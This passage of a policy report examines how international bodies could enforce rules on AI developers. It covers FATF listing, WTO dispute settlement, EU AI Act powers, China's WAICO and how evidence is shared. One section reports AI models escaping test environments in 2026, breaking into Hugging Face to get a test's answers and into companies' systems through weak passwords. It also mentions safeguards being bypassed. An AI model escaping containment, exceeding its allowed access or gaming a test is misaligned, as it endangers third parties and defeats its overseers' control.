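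The United States stayed off the grey list under the normal rules because most of its grades were good. Encouragingly, the other members also gave the lowest grade twice to the most powerful member, although honesty may have been easier when no penalty followed. A listing might not have hurt the United States much anyway, because most international banks need dollars and few could have stopped serving American customers.

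### The trade court that stopped working

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments have to do the punishing themselves. Under the earlier trade agreement, the losing country could block a ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once in almost fifty years. From 1995 they made the procedure nearly automatic:

1. A panel, usually of three experts, decides whether a country has broken a trade rule.
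2. Either side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges for each case.
3. Members adopt the final ruling by reverse consensus, so the loser can no longer block it.
4. If the loser doesn't comply in time, the winner can get permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the trade it is losing.

Downs and colleagues saw this in 1996 as support for their argument, because members had agreed to much freer trade and strengthened the penalties at the same time.

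Retaliation, the last step in World Trade Organization enforcement, works well for large economies. In 2003, after the Appellate Body ruled against American steel tariffs, the European Union threatened tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, choosing products from politically important states. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs within weeks.

Small countries can't put much pressure on large ones with tariffs. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005. If it had put high tariffs on American goods, American exporters would barely have noticed, while Antiguans would have paid more for food and fuel. An arbitrator therefore ruled that it could instead suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year, for instance by selling American films without paying for them. Antigua got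 final permission in 2013 and did not use it.

Brazil, a middle-sized economy, did somewhat better. It won a case over American cotton subsidies and prepared to retaliate against goods and patents worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In response, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton growers, but it kept most of the subsidies for several years.

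Penalties can be too small even between equally powerful countries. Downs and colleagues argue that a penalty must match what the violator gains, but the WTO bases it on what the victim loses. Retaliation also covers only the period after the compliance deadline, so a country can break a rule for about three years while the case goes on and keep the profit.

The United States then stopped the procedure altogether by blocking the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body. A ruling passes unless every member opposes it, but members appoint judges by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States complained that the Appellate Body took too long and invented obligations that members had never accepted, and some other governments partly agreed. The United States blocked every appointment from 2017, and by December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear a case.

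WTO panels still rule on disputes, but a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing to an appeals court that has no judges. In December 2022, panels found that President Trump's first-term tariffs on steel and aluminium broke WTO rules. The Biden administration appealed, saying the WTO had no authority to judge American national security. India and Indonesia have also blocked rulings this way. More than 50 members, including the European Union, China and, since 2025, Britain, have agreed to use a substitute appeals system among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

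Opponents of the tariffs that Trump imposed in 2025 got more from Chinese retaliation and an American court than from the WTO. China, Canada and Brazil all complained to the WTO, but they had little prospect of a binding ruling because the Appellate Body's seats were still empty in 2026. China also used its monopoly on rare earths, metals that carmakers and chip companies need, to retaliate directly. It restricted exports and got a truce in autumn 2025. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs, in cases that American businesses had brought under American law.

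The WTO's rules give members a formal right to punish one another, but using it is expensive, and the strongest member could disable the court. The task force has no formal power to punish. Its penalties come from thousands of separate decisions by banks, which a member would find it hard to veto, but banks punish only customers they can afford to lose.

### Who would pay for a penalty on an AI developer?

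A joint enforcer could publish the names of developers or countries that break the rules and hope that suppliers, insurers and customers react as banks do. Reacting would cost some of these groups much more than others.

| Penalty | Who would apply it | Who else would lose | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | Chip makers, under government orders | Chip makers and their shareholders | Months or years |
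| No cloud computing | Cloud companies | Cloud companies and the developer's customers | Hours or days |
| No insurance | Insurers | Few others, if the developer is a bad risk | At the next renewal |
| No market entry | Governments, or customers | Customers who relied on the models | Weeks or months |

Chip makers are the least likely to act on their own, because each refusal loses a large sale and may hand it to a competitor. A government has to order them to refuse, and it then faces the pressure that Trump gave in to over the H200. Withholding chips also works slowly, since the developer keeps the ones it already has. It is also hard to single out an American developer. Dutch chip-making machines and Korean memory go to chip manufacturers, so withholding them would hurt every developer, as well as Dutch and Korean companies that use AI.

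Cloud companies could stop an offender's training within hours while leaving its existing services running, which would spare hospitals and other customers. But the largest cloud companies have stakes in AI developers. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. Cutting off cloud computing would also have no effect on Google or Meta, which own their data centres. It would work best against a smaller developer that rents its computers from a company with no stake in it.

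Insurers resemble banks most closely, because an insurer that turns away a dangerous client protects its own money. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, though no treaty required it. But excluding AI in general gives no developer a reason to be more careful. Insurers would need inspectors' reports to tell careful developers from reckless ones.

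A rich developer could also go without insurance unless someone required it. Shipping solved this problem with an international convention that requires oil tankers to carry proof of insurance against spills. Ports can turn away a tanker that has none, so an insurer's refusal can keep it out of business. Governments and large companies could demand similar proof from developers before buying a model. Premiums would still reflect only part of the danger, because no insurer could pay for the worst disasters.

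The cost of shutting a developer out of a market depends on how good its competitors are. Suppose a country's businesses get $10 billion a year of value from one developer's models and could get $9 billion from the next best. A ban would cost the country $1 billion a year. If the developer earns $3 billion a year there, it would lose three times as much. But if the next best models were worth only $5 billion, the ban would cost the country $5 billion and the developer still only $3 billion. A ban therefore costs a country most when it targets a clear leader, which is the developer that most needs watching. The developer's home state may also retaliate, as Washington has threatened to do over European fines on American technology companies.

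These penalties would all be less automatic than the ones banks impose on listed countries. Banks avoid those countries largely because regulators at home fine them for laundering money. Cloud companies, insurers and large customers have no similar reason to avoid a developer that fails an inspection. Governments could create one by making them share liability for the harm such a developer causes. The law would apply to every later case, so ministers wouldn't have to decide each time whether to punish a company from a friendly country. Governments could still repeal it when it became inconvenient, much as the Treasury abandoned ownership reporting 15 months after it began.

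## How the European Union enforces rules on AI developers

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials can fine AI developers or take their models off the market without asking governments to vote on each case. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, used the Act to demand information from more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission didn't need permission from the US or Chinese government, because the Act covers anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they built it.

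### What the Commission can do

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

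The Commission's AI Office supervises the models. A case can go through four steps:

1. The Office demands documents and information, and warns of the fines for false or incomplete answers.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative.
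3. The Commission can tell the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after a test has raised serious concern about it.
4. The Commission can open formal proceedings and send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer gets at least 21 days to reply. The Commission can then fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

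The Act itself sets out the first three steps in the European Commission's *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on testing and *Article 93* on corrections. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for the last step, along with a faster procedure for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

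A developer with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined at most €600 million. If it earns a fifth of that turnover in Europe, losing the European market would cost it €4 billion a year. Exclusion is therefore a much bigger threat than a fine, though European customers would lose the model too.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, including everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also require the developer to turn off logging of the testers' activity. OpenAI and Anthropic have given less access to the evaluators they invited, and Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to any of this access.

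The European Union questions developers and tests their models, but it does not count chips or monitor training runs. Mondaq, a legal news site, lists visits to premises and interviews with staff among the powers of the EU's AI Office over AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. The AI Act's articles on models provide for documents and testing instead. These powers would probably pose little threat to a developer that hid a model completely.

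The European Commission decides whether a company broke the rules, without a vote by governments. Its 27 commissioners, one from each member state, can decide by majority, and the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from their governments. The Commission must consult the member states' Board before a test, but the Board has no veto. Governments are therefore much less able to obstruct a decision than they were in the cases of Iran and Syria, whose allies caused years of delay.

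A developer can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In 2009 the Commission fined the American chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market power, and a court cancelled the fine in 2022. Because the courts do overturn its decisions, the Commission's findings should be more believable to outsiders, but the Intel ruling came 13 years after the fine, which is longer than most frontier developers have existed.

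Member states do most of the enforcement for AI systems, as opposed to models. If a Spanish bank uses software from a small supplier to decide who gets a loan, Spanish authorities enforce the rules. The AI Office takes over when the same company made both the system and its underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI that EU institutions use.

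### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents AI developers in their dealings with the Office. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak had reported on the requests by 26 August, so the earlier date is more likely to be right.

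The Commission sent two sets of requests. The first required more than 30 companies to explain how they follow the copyright and transparency rules. These companies had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The second asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that it had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

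In October, news outlets reported that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had found those documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

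On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) found nothing further. After four months of enforcement, the Commission had not opened a formal case against a model developer, announced a test of a model or fined anyone under these rules.

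This is a decent start by the standards of international bodies, since the IAEA's board took more than three years to refer Iran to the Security Council the first time. But the EU's pace is slow compared with AI development. If proceedings open in January, that will be about six months after OpenAI disclosed its break-in, and the company will already have moved on to GPT-6.2.

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups published an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, partly because it has so few staff.

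### Who does the work

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, had earlier reported that 40 of 140 staff worked on safety. The compliance team has about one official for each company that received a copyright request, and it also has other work. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts. These depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story, described the new staff as already joining.

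Outside experts make up for some of this. The Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists, mostly academics, who can formally alert it to systemic risks. The Commission chose no more than three from any one country, and its published list includes Americans and a Chinese national. The Commission can also appoint panel members to test a model. In principle, a Chinese expert could examine an American company's model on the EU's behalf, though the company could object that the expert was not independent, and the US government would certainly object too.

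The Commission is also building its own secure facilities to test the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the facilities are ready, it will presumably have to run many of its tests on the developers' computers.

Member states are further behind. Most of the 27 missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce their share of the Act and a single contact point for the public. A year later, the Commission was still reminding them to appoint and properly fund the authorities.

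The rules those authorities will spend most of their time enforcing have also been delayed. They cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or form part of medical devices. Most were due to apply from August 2026 and the rest from August 2027. An amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Cybersecurity360's *EU AI Act* dates the law's publication to 24 July 2026, nine days before the first deadline. A company that had spent money to meet that deadline might reasonably wait to see whether the next one holds before preparing for it.

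The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. A central office with a few dozen specialists was more or less ready by then, but many national governments were not.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

According to The Next Web, the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out through an unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic's three incidents happened because its testing partner had misconfigured an environment that was supposed to be a simulation. Claude therefore had a real internet connection and got into real companies' systems, partly through weak passwords.

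The two companies informed the Commission of the incidents shortly before the public heard about them, officials told Reuters (*Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, carried by Financial Express). The companies deserve credit for reporting the incidents, but the Commission had not discovered them itself.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, an unofficial copy of the text. Several lawyers argued in October that this puts testing outside the Office's authority. A Commission official replied that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's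 *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that this happened with Hugging Face, and expects the official's broad reading of the Act to be disputed in court.

The official's argument is a little odd, because a model doesn't go on sale by escaping, but the Commission has two better ones. First, Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them, as well as from selling them. A developer that tests a model that is good at hacking in an insecure environment may have failed to do that, and people familiar with the planned cases gave Bloomberg a similar explanation. Second, the exemption covers only models that are not yet on the market. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, which The Next Web calls the company's flagship. If Europeans could already use Sol in July, OpenAI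 can hardly claim the exemption by describing it as a prototype.

OpenAI could also object that its break-in came before 2 August, when the Commission's powers began. This looks like the weaker defence, because the duties were already a year old by then. No court has yet ruled on either point.

Suppose the same thing happened again in 2027. Before the escape, the Office could ask the developer how it seals its test environments. It has already asked whether models run in places they cannot break out of. It would not supervise the test. After the escape, it could demand the logs, test the model and order better containment. If it acted urgently, it could keep the model off the European market in the meantime. A fine might follow a year or two later.

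This would give other developers a good reason to seal their tests more carefully, but it would not have stopped the models from getting out. The official also reads the Act as applying only where there is a link to Europe. If a model escaped from a laboratory in California and broke into a hospital's computers in Kenya, the Office might have no case unless it could rely on the wider duty in Article 55.

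A court could weaken the Office's position much further by ruling that the exemption covers every unreleased model. The Office would then have no say over the months when a developer first discovers what a new model can do, when, judging by the summer's break-ins, the danger may be greatest. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models, and whether AI systems might soon improve themselves. Loss of control and self-improvement can both happen long before a model is on sale.

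### Why Brussels supervises the models itself

The Union could have left model developers to national regulators, as it does with privacy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases. This spares the company from dealing with 27 regulators. But Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all put their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator led the cases against most of the largest technology companies.

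Critics, including some other national regulators, accused Ireland of being slow and lenient towards companies that provide a large share of its tax revenue. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The Irish regulator rejected the criticism and said the cases were complex and the procedure cumbersome. It has since imposed most of Europe's largest privacy fines, which weakens the charge of leniency, but in several of those cases other regulators had pushed for a tougher outcome.

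The best-known case began in 2013, when Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook (now Meta) was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. After years of litigation, the Irish regulator proposed in 2022 to order Meta to stop the transfers but not to fine it. The Austrian, French, German and Spanish regulators objected to at least part of this proposal, and the Irish regulator would not accept their objections.

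The dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, where each country's regulator has a vote. The board settles such disputes by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it can't reach two thirds in time. In April 2023 it told Ireland's regulator to fine Meta between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. The next month the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest privacy fine up to then.

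This matters beyond privacy because a joint board outvoted the regulator of the country where a valuable company was based, and that regulator obeyed. This was easier because the board's members are independent regulators, who don't have to protect their governments' trade or alliances, and because Irish law had to give effect to the board's decision. Ireland also had less at stake than the United States would have had, since Meta is an American company with an office in Dublin.

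The fine came ten years after the complaint, and Meta never had to stop the transfers. In July 2023, before the order to stop them took effect, the Commission approved a new arrangement for sending data to the United States.

In 2025 the Union adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, national regulators will normally have 15 months to investigate a case, and up to 12 more if it is complex. The lead regulator stays in charge, so the reform addresses the delays but still leaves the board to deal with the suspicion of favouritism.

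OpenAI and Anthropic both have European offices in Dublin, so if the AI Act had copied the privacy system, the break-in cases would probably have gone to Ireland. The Act's preamble justifies central supervision on grounds of expertise. That is sensible, since few national regulators could test a frontier model and it would be wasteful for all 27 to learn how. But the Union had already put the Commission in charge of the largest online platforms in 2022, and lawmakers had Ireland's record very much in mind.

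| | Privacy law | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Regulator where the company has its main European office | AI Office |
| Who decides | The same regulator, unless the joint board overrules it | European Commission |
| Largest fine | 4% of turnover or €20 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Independent of politicians | Yes, by law | No |

### Threats from Washington

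The last row of the table shows the drawback of central supervision. The AI Office is a department of the Commission, and the commissioners who would approve a fine on OpenAI also negotiate tariffs with the United States. The Commission might treat a company leniently to protect European carmakers from tariffs, much as Ireland might have done to protect its own tax revenue.

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law meant to stop the largest technology companies from shutting out competitors. Soares reports that President Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". He had also threatened a trade investigation in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined the social network X, the US government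 barred a former European commissioner and several campaigners from entering the country.

Some signs suggest that US pressure affects EU enforcement. According to press reports, the Commission held back the 2025 Google fine for a few days after its trade commissioner raised concerns. The July 2026 fine was well under 1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, although the law allows up to 10%. It would be hard to show that Washington caused the delay to the high-risk AI rules, because many European companies wanted it as well as American ones, and the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

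The threats seem to have changed the timing and perhaps the size of penalties, without stopping them. The Commission still issued the 2025 fine. According to etailment, Google changed how it displays search results in September 2026 so that its other services no longer get better treatment. The Commission sent its first AI Act requests within five weeks of Trump's latest threat, and it is now preparing cases against two of the most valuable American AI companies. But outsiders cannot see which cases it has decided not to open, and a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act would be a better test of its willingness to enforce the law than more requests would.

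A direct order from Washington would be harder to deal with than a tariff. The US government could tell a developer to refuse a Commission demand for a model's weights, much as it asked two companies that September to keep new models from British testers. Britain could only lobby, whereas the Commission could fine the developer for refusing and then bar the model from Europe. The developer would probably still obey Washington, which can take its models offline everywhere.

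### How far others could copy the Union

The Union's most useful idea for a joint enforcer is that inspection can be a condition of selling in a market, as Hassabis also proposes for the United States. This avoids the question of whether a developer's home state will let inspectors in, because the developer has to give them access to sell there. Other countries could do the same without a treaty between the United States and China, and several medium-sized ones could share a testing office.

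A group of countries using the EU's approach would need a large market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer willing to give up some of its European sales would be even more willing to give up sales in a smaller group of countries. Like Hassabis's plan, the EU's rules also don't reach a developer that stays out of the market. The Commission signed the leaders' call in September for a new international institution, which suggests it doesn't think its own powers are enough.

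EU enforcement would also do little to reassure the Chinese government about American developers. China has no seat in EU institutions and would see little of the evidence, because the Commission must keep most of what it learns about a company confidential.

The courts and the ability to outvote members are much harder to copy. France accepts that the Commission can overrule it because it gets a great deal from the Union, including a market for its farmers, a currency and a large say in other members' laws. Giving that up over one AI company would make no sense. A new AI body would offer its members far less, so a government that lost an important vote could leave without losing much. Even the Union has found it easier to fine foreign companies than to punish its own governments, for instance over budget deficits.

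The European Union has also had few frontier developers of its own to protect. In November 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on general-purpose models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had Mistral, a promising new developer, and Germany had a smaller one, Aleph Alpha. The three governments did not entirely get their way, but their resistance suggests that the rules might have been weaker if the leading developers had been European instead of American. A severe ruling against Mistral would therefore be better evidence than fines on American companies that other joint enforcers could discipline their own members' companies.

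## What happens when states or members are left out

China has no say when the European Union investigates OpenAI, and most joint enforcement bodies would leave some states or members in a similar position. Some states would be outside the body, some members would lack information or votes that others have, and some members would lose their rights as a penalty.

| Who is left out | Inspectors' access | Trust in findings | Chance of a rival body |
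|---|---|---|---|
| A state outside the body | None, unless the state agrees to it separately | The state can dismiss findings as its rivals' opinion | Highest, because the state gives up nothing by founding one |
| A member without the evidence or votes that others have | Unchanged at first | The member has to take others' word | Low, unless many members share the grievance |
| A member that has lost its rights | Continues on paper, if the rules still bind the member | The member stops accepting findings, whatever the others think | Grows the longer the suspension lasts |

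### China and the testing network

Government institutes that test AI models cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has no power to inspect anyone. The institutes compare methods, and in 2026 they finished their first joint guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model.

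The international network of AI safety institutes began in 2024 without China. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), politics was not the only factor in choosing members, since Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement but Kenya got the last place among the first members instead. In February 2025, China launched an association of research bodies that it describes as its counterpart to the foreign institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Meinhardt and Webster's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* interprets the association as a way for China to take part in international discussions.

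China's absence has so far limited testers' access less than one might expect, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. American government testers evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 without asking anyone in China for access. But testers who download a model see it only after its release and learn little about how the company trained it. The American government is not trying very hard to learn more. In August 2026 the White House told American companies that its testing programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

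Trust has suffered more. The network's American institute, which is part of NIST, promised in February 2026 to "advocate for U.S. interests" there (NIST, 2026). Any government would do the same, but a Chinese official has little reason to accept a safety standard from a group in which the United States pursues its interests and China can't pursue its own.

Chinese state media go further and say that American companies use safety to keep control of the technology. In September 2026, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to keep that control, and criticised Anthropic for withholding its most powerful models from China, Business Standard reported. The same account later wrote that Anthropic wanted to turn its company standards into American ones and slow everyone else down, according to UDN's *央視「玉淵譚天」反擊 指用Anthropic等於把數據交給美國*. When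 Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development, a *China Daily* editorial replied that a global framework "that excludes China is not quite global" and described the plan as an attempt to blunt China's advance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

The complaint has some basis, because Amodei does want tighter chip controls on China and wants America to keep its lead. But his position doesn't show that the dangers are invented. Tencent's agents have misbehaved too, and China's own standards agency warns that AI may escape human control. More evidence of danger still won't settle the complaint, because it is about who writes the rules.

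Excluding a few people can also lead many others to stay away. In March 2026 a leading AI conference barred certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list. China's main association of scientific societies and several other groups then boycotted the conference, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*.

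### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had been the first to ratify the treaty, according to the state news agency Xinhua. The treaty needs three ratifications to take effect. A Russian government resolution accepting the treaty came into force on 26 November, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru, so the treaty probably needed at most one more ratification by the end of the month.

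WAICO's members include Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country had signed at the founding.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the treaty article by article. Any state may apply to join. A council of all members decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting. Two thirds of the members must attend, so with 38 members, 26 must be present and 18 votes could carry a decision. China has no veto, though it hosts the organisation and has led the project from the start. The organisation is to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, train people, and align members' rules and technical standards. It covers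 only civilian AI, and its functions do not include inspections or penalties.

WAICO could therefore become a rival source of standards rather than a rival inspectorate. Magliveras thinks it might adopt binding principles that the UN would find hard to ignore. A developer that failed a test in London could then cite a Shanghai standard that it met, and governments would have to decide which standard to accept.

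WAICO's members haven't yet had to choose between it and other international efforts. Kenya also belongs to the testing network, and Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan all signed the leaders' call for a new institution. Many members seem to have joined for the training and technology. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China presents itself as speaking for developing countries "who are being left behind in the AI race".

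China would probably have founded WAICO even if the testing network had let it in, because WAICO grew out of a governance initiative that China announced in 2023, before the network existed. Inviting China into the network now might improve testing, but it would not give Laos or Zambia the computers and training they want.

In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. If it joined, the United States would have one vote among 39 in a body whose rules it did not help write. China would be in roughly the same position if it joined an American-led coalition.

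### The Iraqi declaration of 2002

Members can be left out too. In November 2002 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give a complete account of its weapons programmes, and on 7 December Iraq handed over nearly 12,000 pages. The Council's 15 members had agreed that none of them would read it until inspectors had removed dangerous material from the text. Within two days the United States had persuaded the Council's president, the Colombian ambassador, to release the full text to the five permanent members. The ten elected members waited until 17 December for an edited version about a quarter as long.

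The declaration was edited mainly because it contained information about designing nuclear weapons. The five permanent members already had such weapons, but Syria, one of the ten elected members, did not, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five to help anyone else get them. That was a good reason to withhold some pages. But the inspectors reportedly also removed the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq, though the names would not have helped anyone design a bomb. Some of those companies came from the permanent members' own countries.

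Syria protested, Norway complained of being treated as a second-class member, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the episode unfortunate. On 19 December, two days after the ten received their copies, the United States said Iraq's declaration put the country in "material breach" of the Council's demands.

Inspections in Iraq went on as before, so the unequal treatment didn't affect the inspectors' access. Its effect on trust is harder to measure, partly because five of the ten elected members were replaced when their terms ended in December. In March 2003 the United States and Britain withdrew a resolution clearing the way for war because they couldn't get the nine votes they needed. The undecided governments had many reasons to hold back, including the inspectors' reports and opposition at home. France, Russia and China had read every page and weren't persuaded either. Showing all 15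 members the same evidence would have been fairer, but they would probably still have disagreed.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

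Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. But the department's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Unlike the elected members in 2002, who at least knew why they couldn't read certain pages, America's allies lost access in 2026 without seeing the evidence against the models. It seems Anthropic hadn't seen the evidence either.

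The allies had been using Mythos 5 for defence. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could use it to find security flaws in systems such as power and water supplies, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

The G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. They discussed a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the best American models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that broader access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The summit ended without a deal.

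The partners could have been countries or companies, so a French electricity company might have used a model that France's own testing institute had no right to examine. Such access protects power stations but doesn't help a government judge whether the model is safe or whether its developer broke a rule. Washington would also have chosen the partners and could have dropped them, as happened three months later when Britain's testers briefly lost access.

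Rasser wants Congress to set up an agency to review models, with proportionate remedies, and wants allies eventually to recognise each other's evaluations. This would suit Britain or Japan, which have institutes whose work others could recognise, but most states have nothing comparable to offer in return.

### Can members vote on evidence they may not see?

Governments on the IAEA board already vote on inspectors' reports without seeing all the photographs and company records behind them. They can accept this because the inspectors answer to the whole board. It is much harder to accept when one member holds the evidence and has a stake in the result.

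The accused has an even better reason to object, because it can't properly answer a document it isn't allowed to study. In 2008 IAEA inspectors questioned Iran about documents suggesting that it had worked on a nuclear warhead. Other governments had supplied the documents, and the agency did not have permission to give Iran copies of some of them. Iran called the documents forgeries, though its denial might have been false.

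The easiest remedy is a better summary. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposes a standard report listing which version of a model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, what methods and statistics they used and which dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide, without repeating the test, whether to rely on it. AISI notes that Canada's institute has argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help an attacker, such as questions about biological weapons. Such summaries would be enough for most votes, but a government that suspects the tester of lying will want to see the underlying evidence.

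Governments that cannot see the full evidence could rely on experts with security clearances to read it. Suppose a finding is based on a faulty test, and each expert has a 60% chance of noticing. If the experts work independently, the chance that they all miss the fault is 40% with one expert, about 6% with three and about 1% with five, so a board of 35 governments would not need 35 experts. But five experts who trained at the same American laboratory might all miss the same fault. And if the home state grants the clearances, it can reject sceptics, so the rules would have to limit how many nominees it may turn away.

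British courts use a similar arrangement in some deportation cases. A lawyer with a security clearance sees the secret evidence on behalf of the person the government wants to deport, but can then hardly speak to that person about it. These lawyers have complained that this makes it hard to challenge the evidence. A Kenyan expert would be in a similar position, able to tell ministers in Nairobi that a finding was sound but not why. Still, ministers would probably rather trust their own expert than an assurance from Washington or Beijing.

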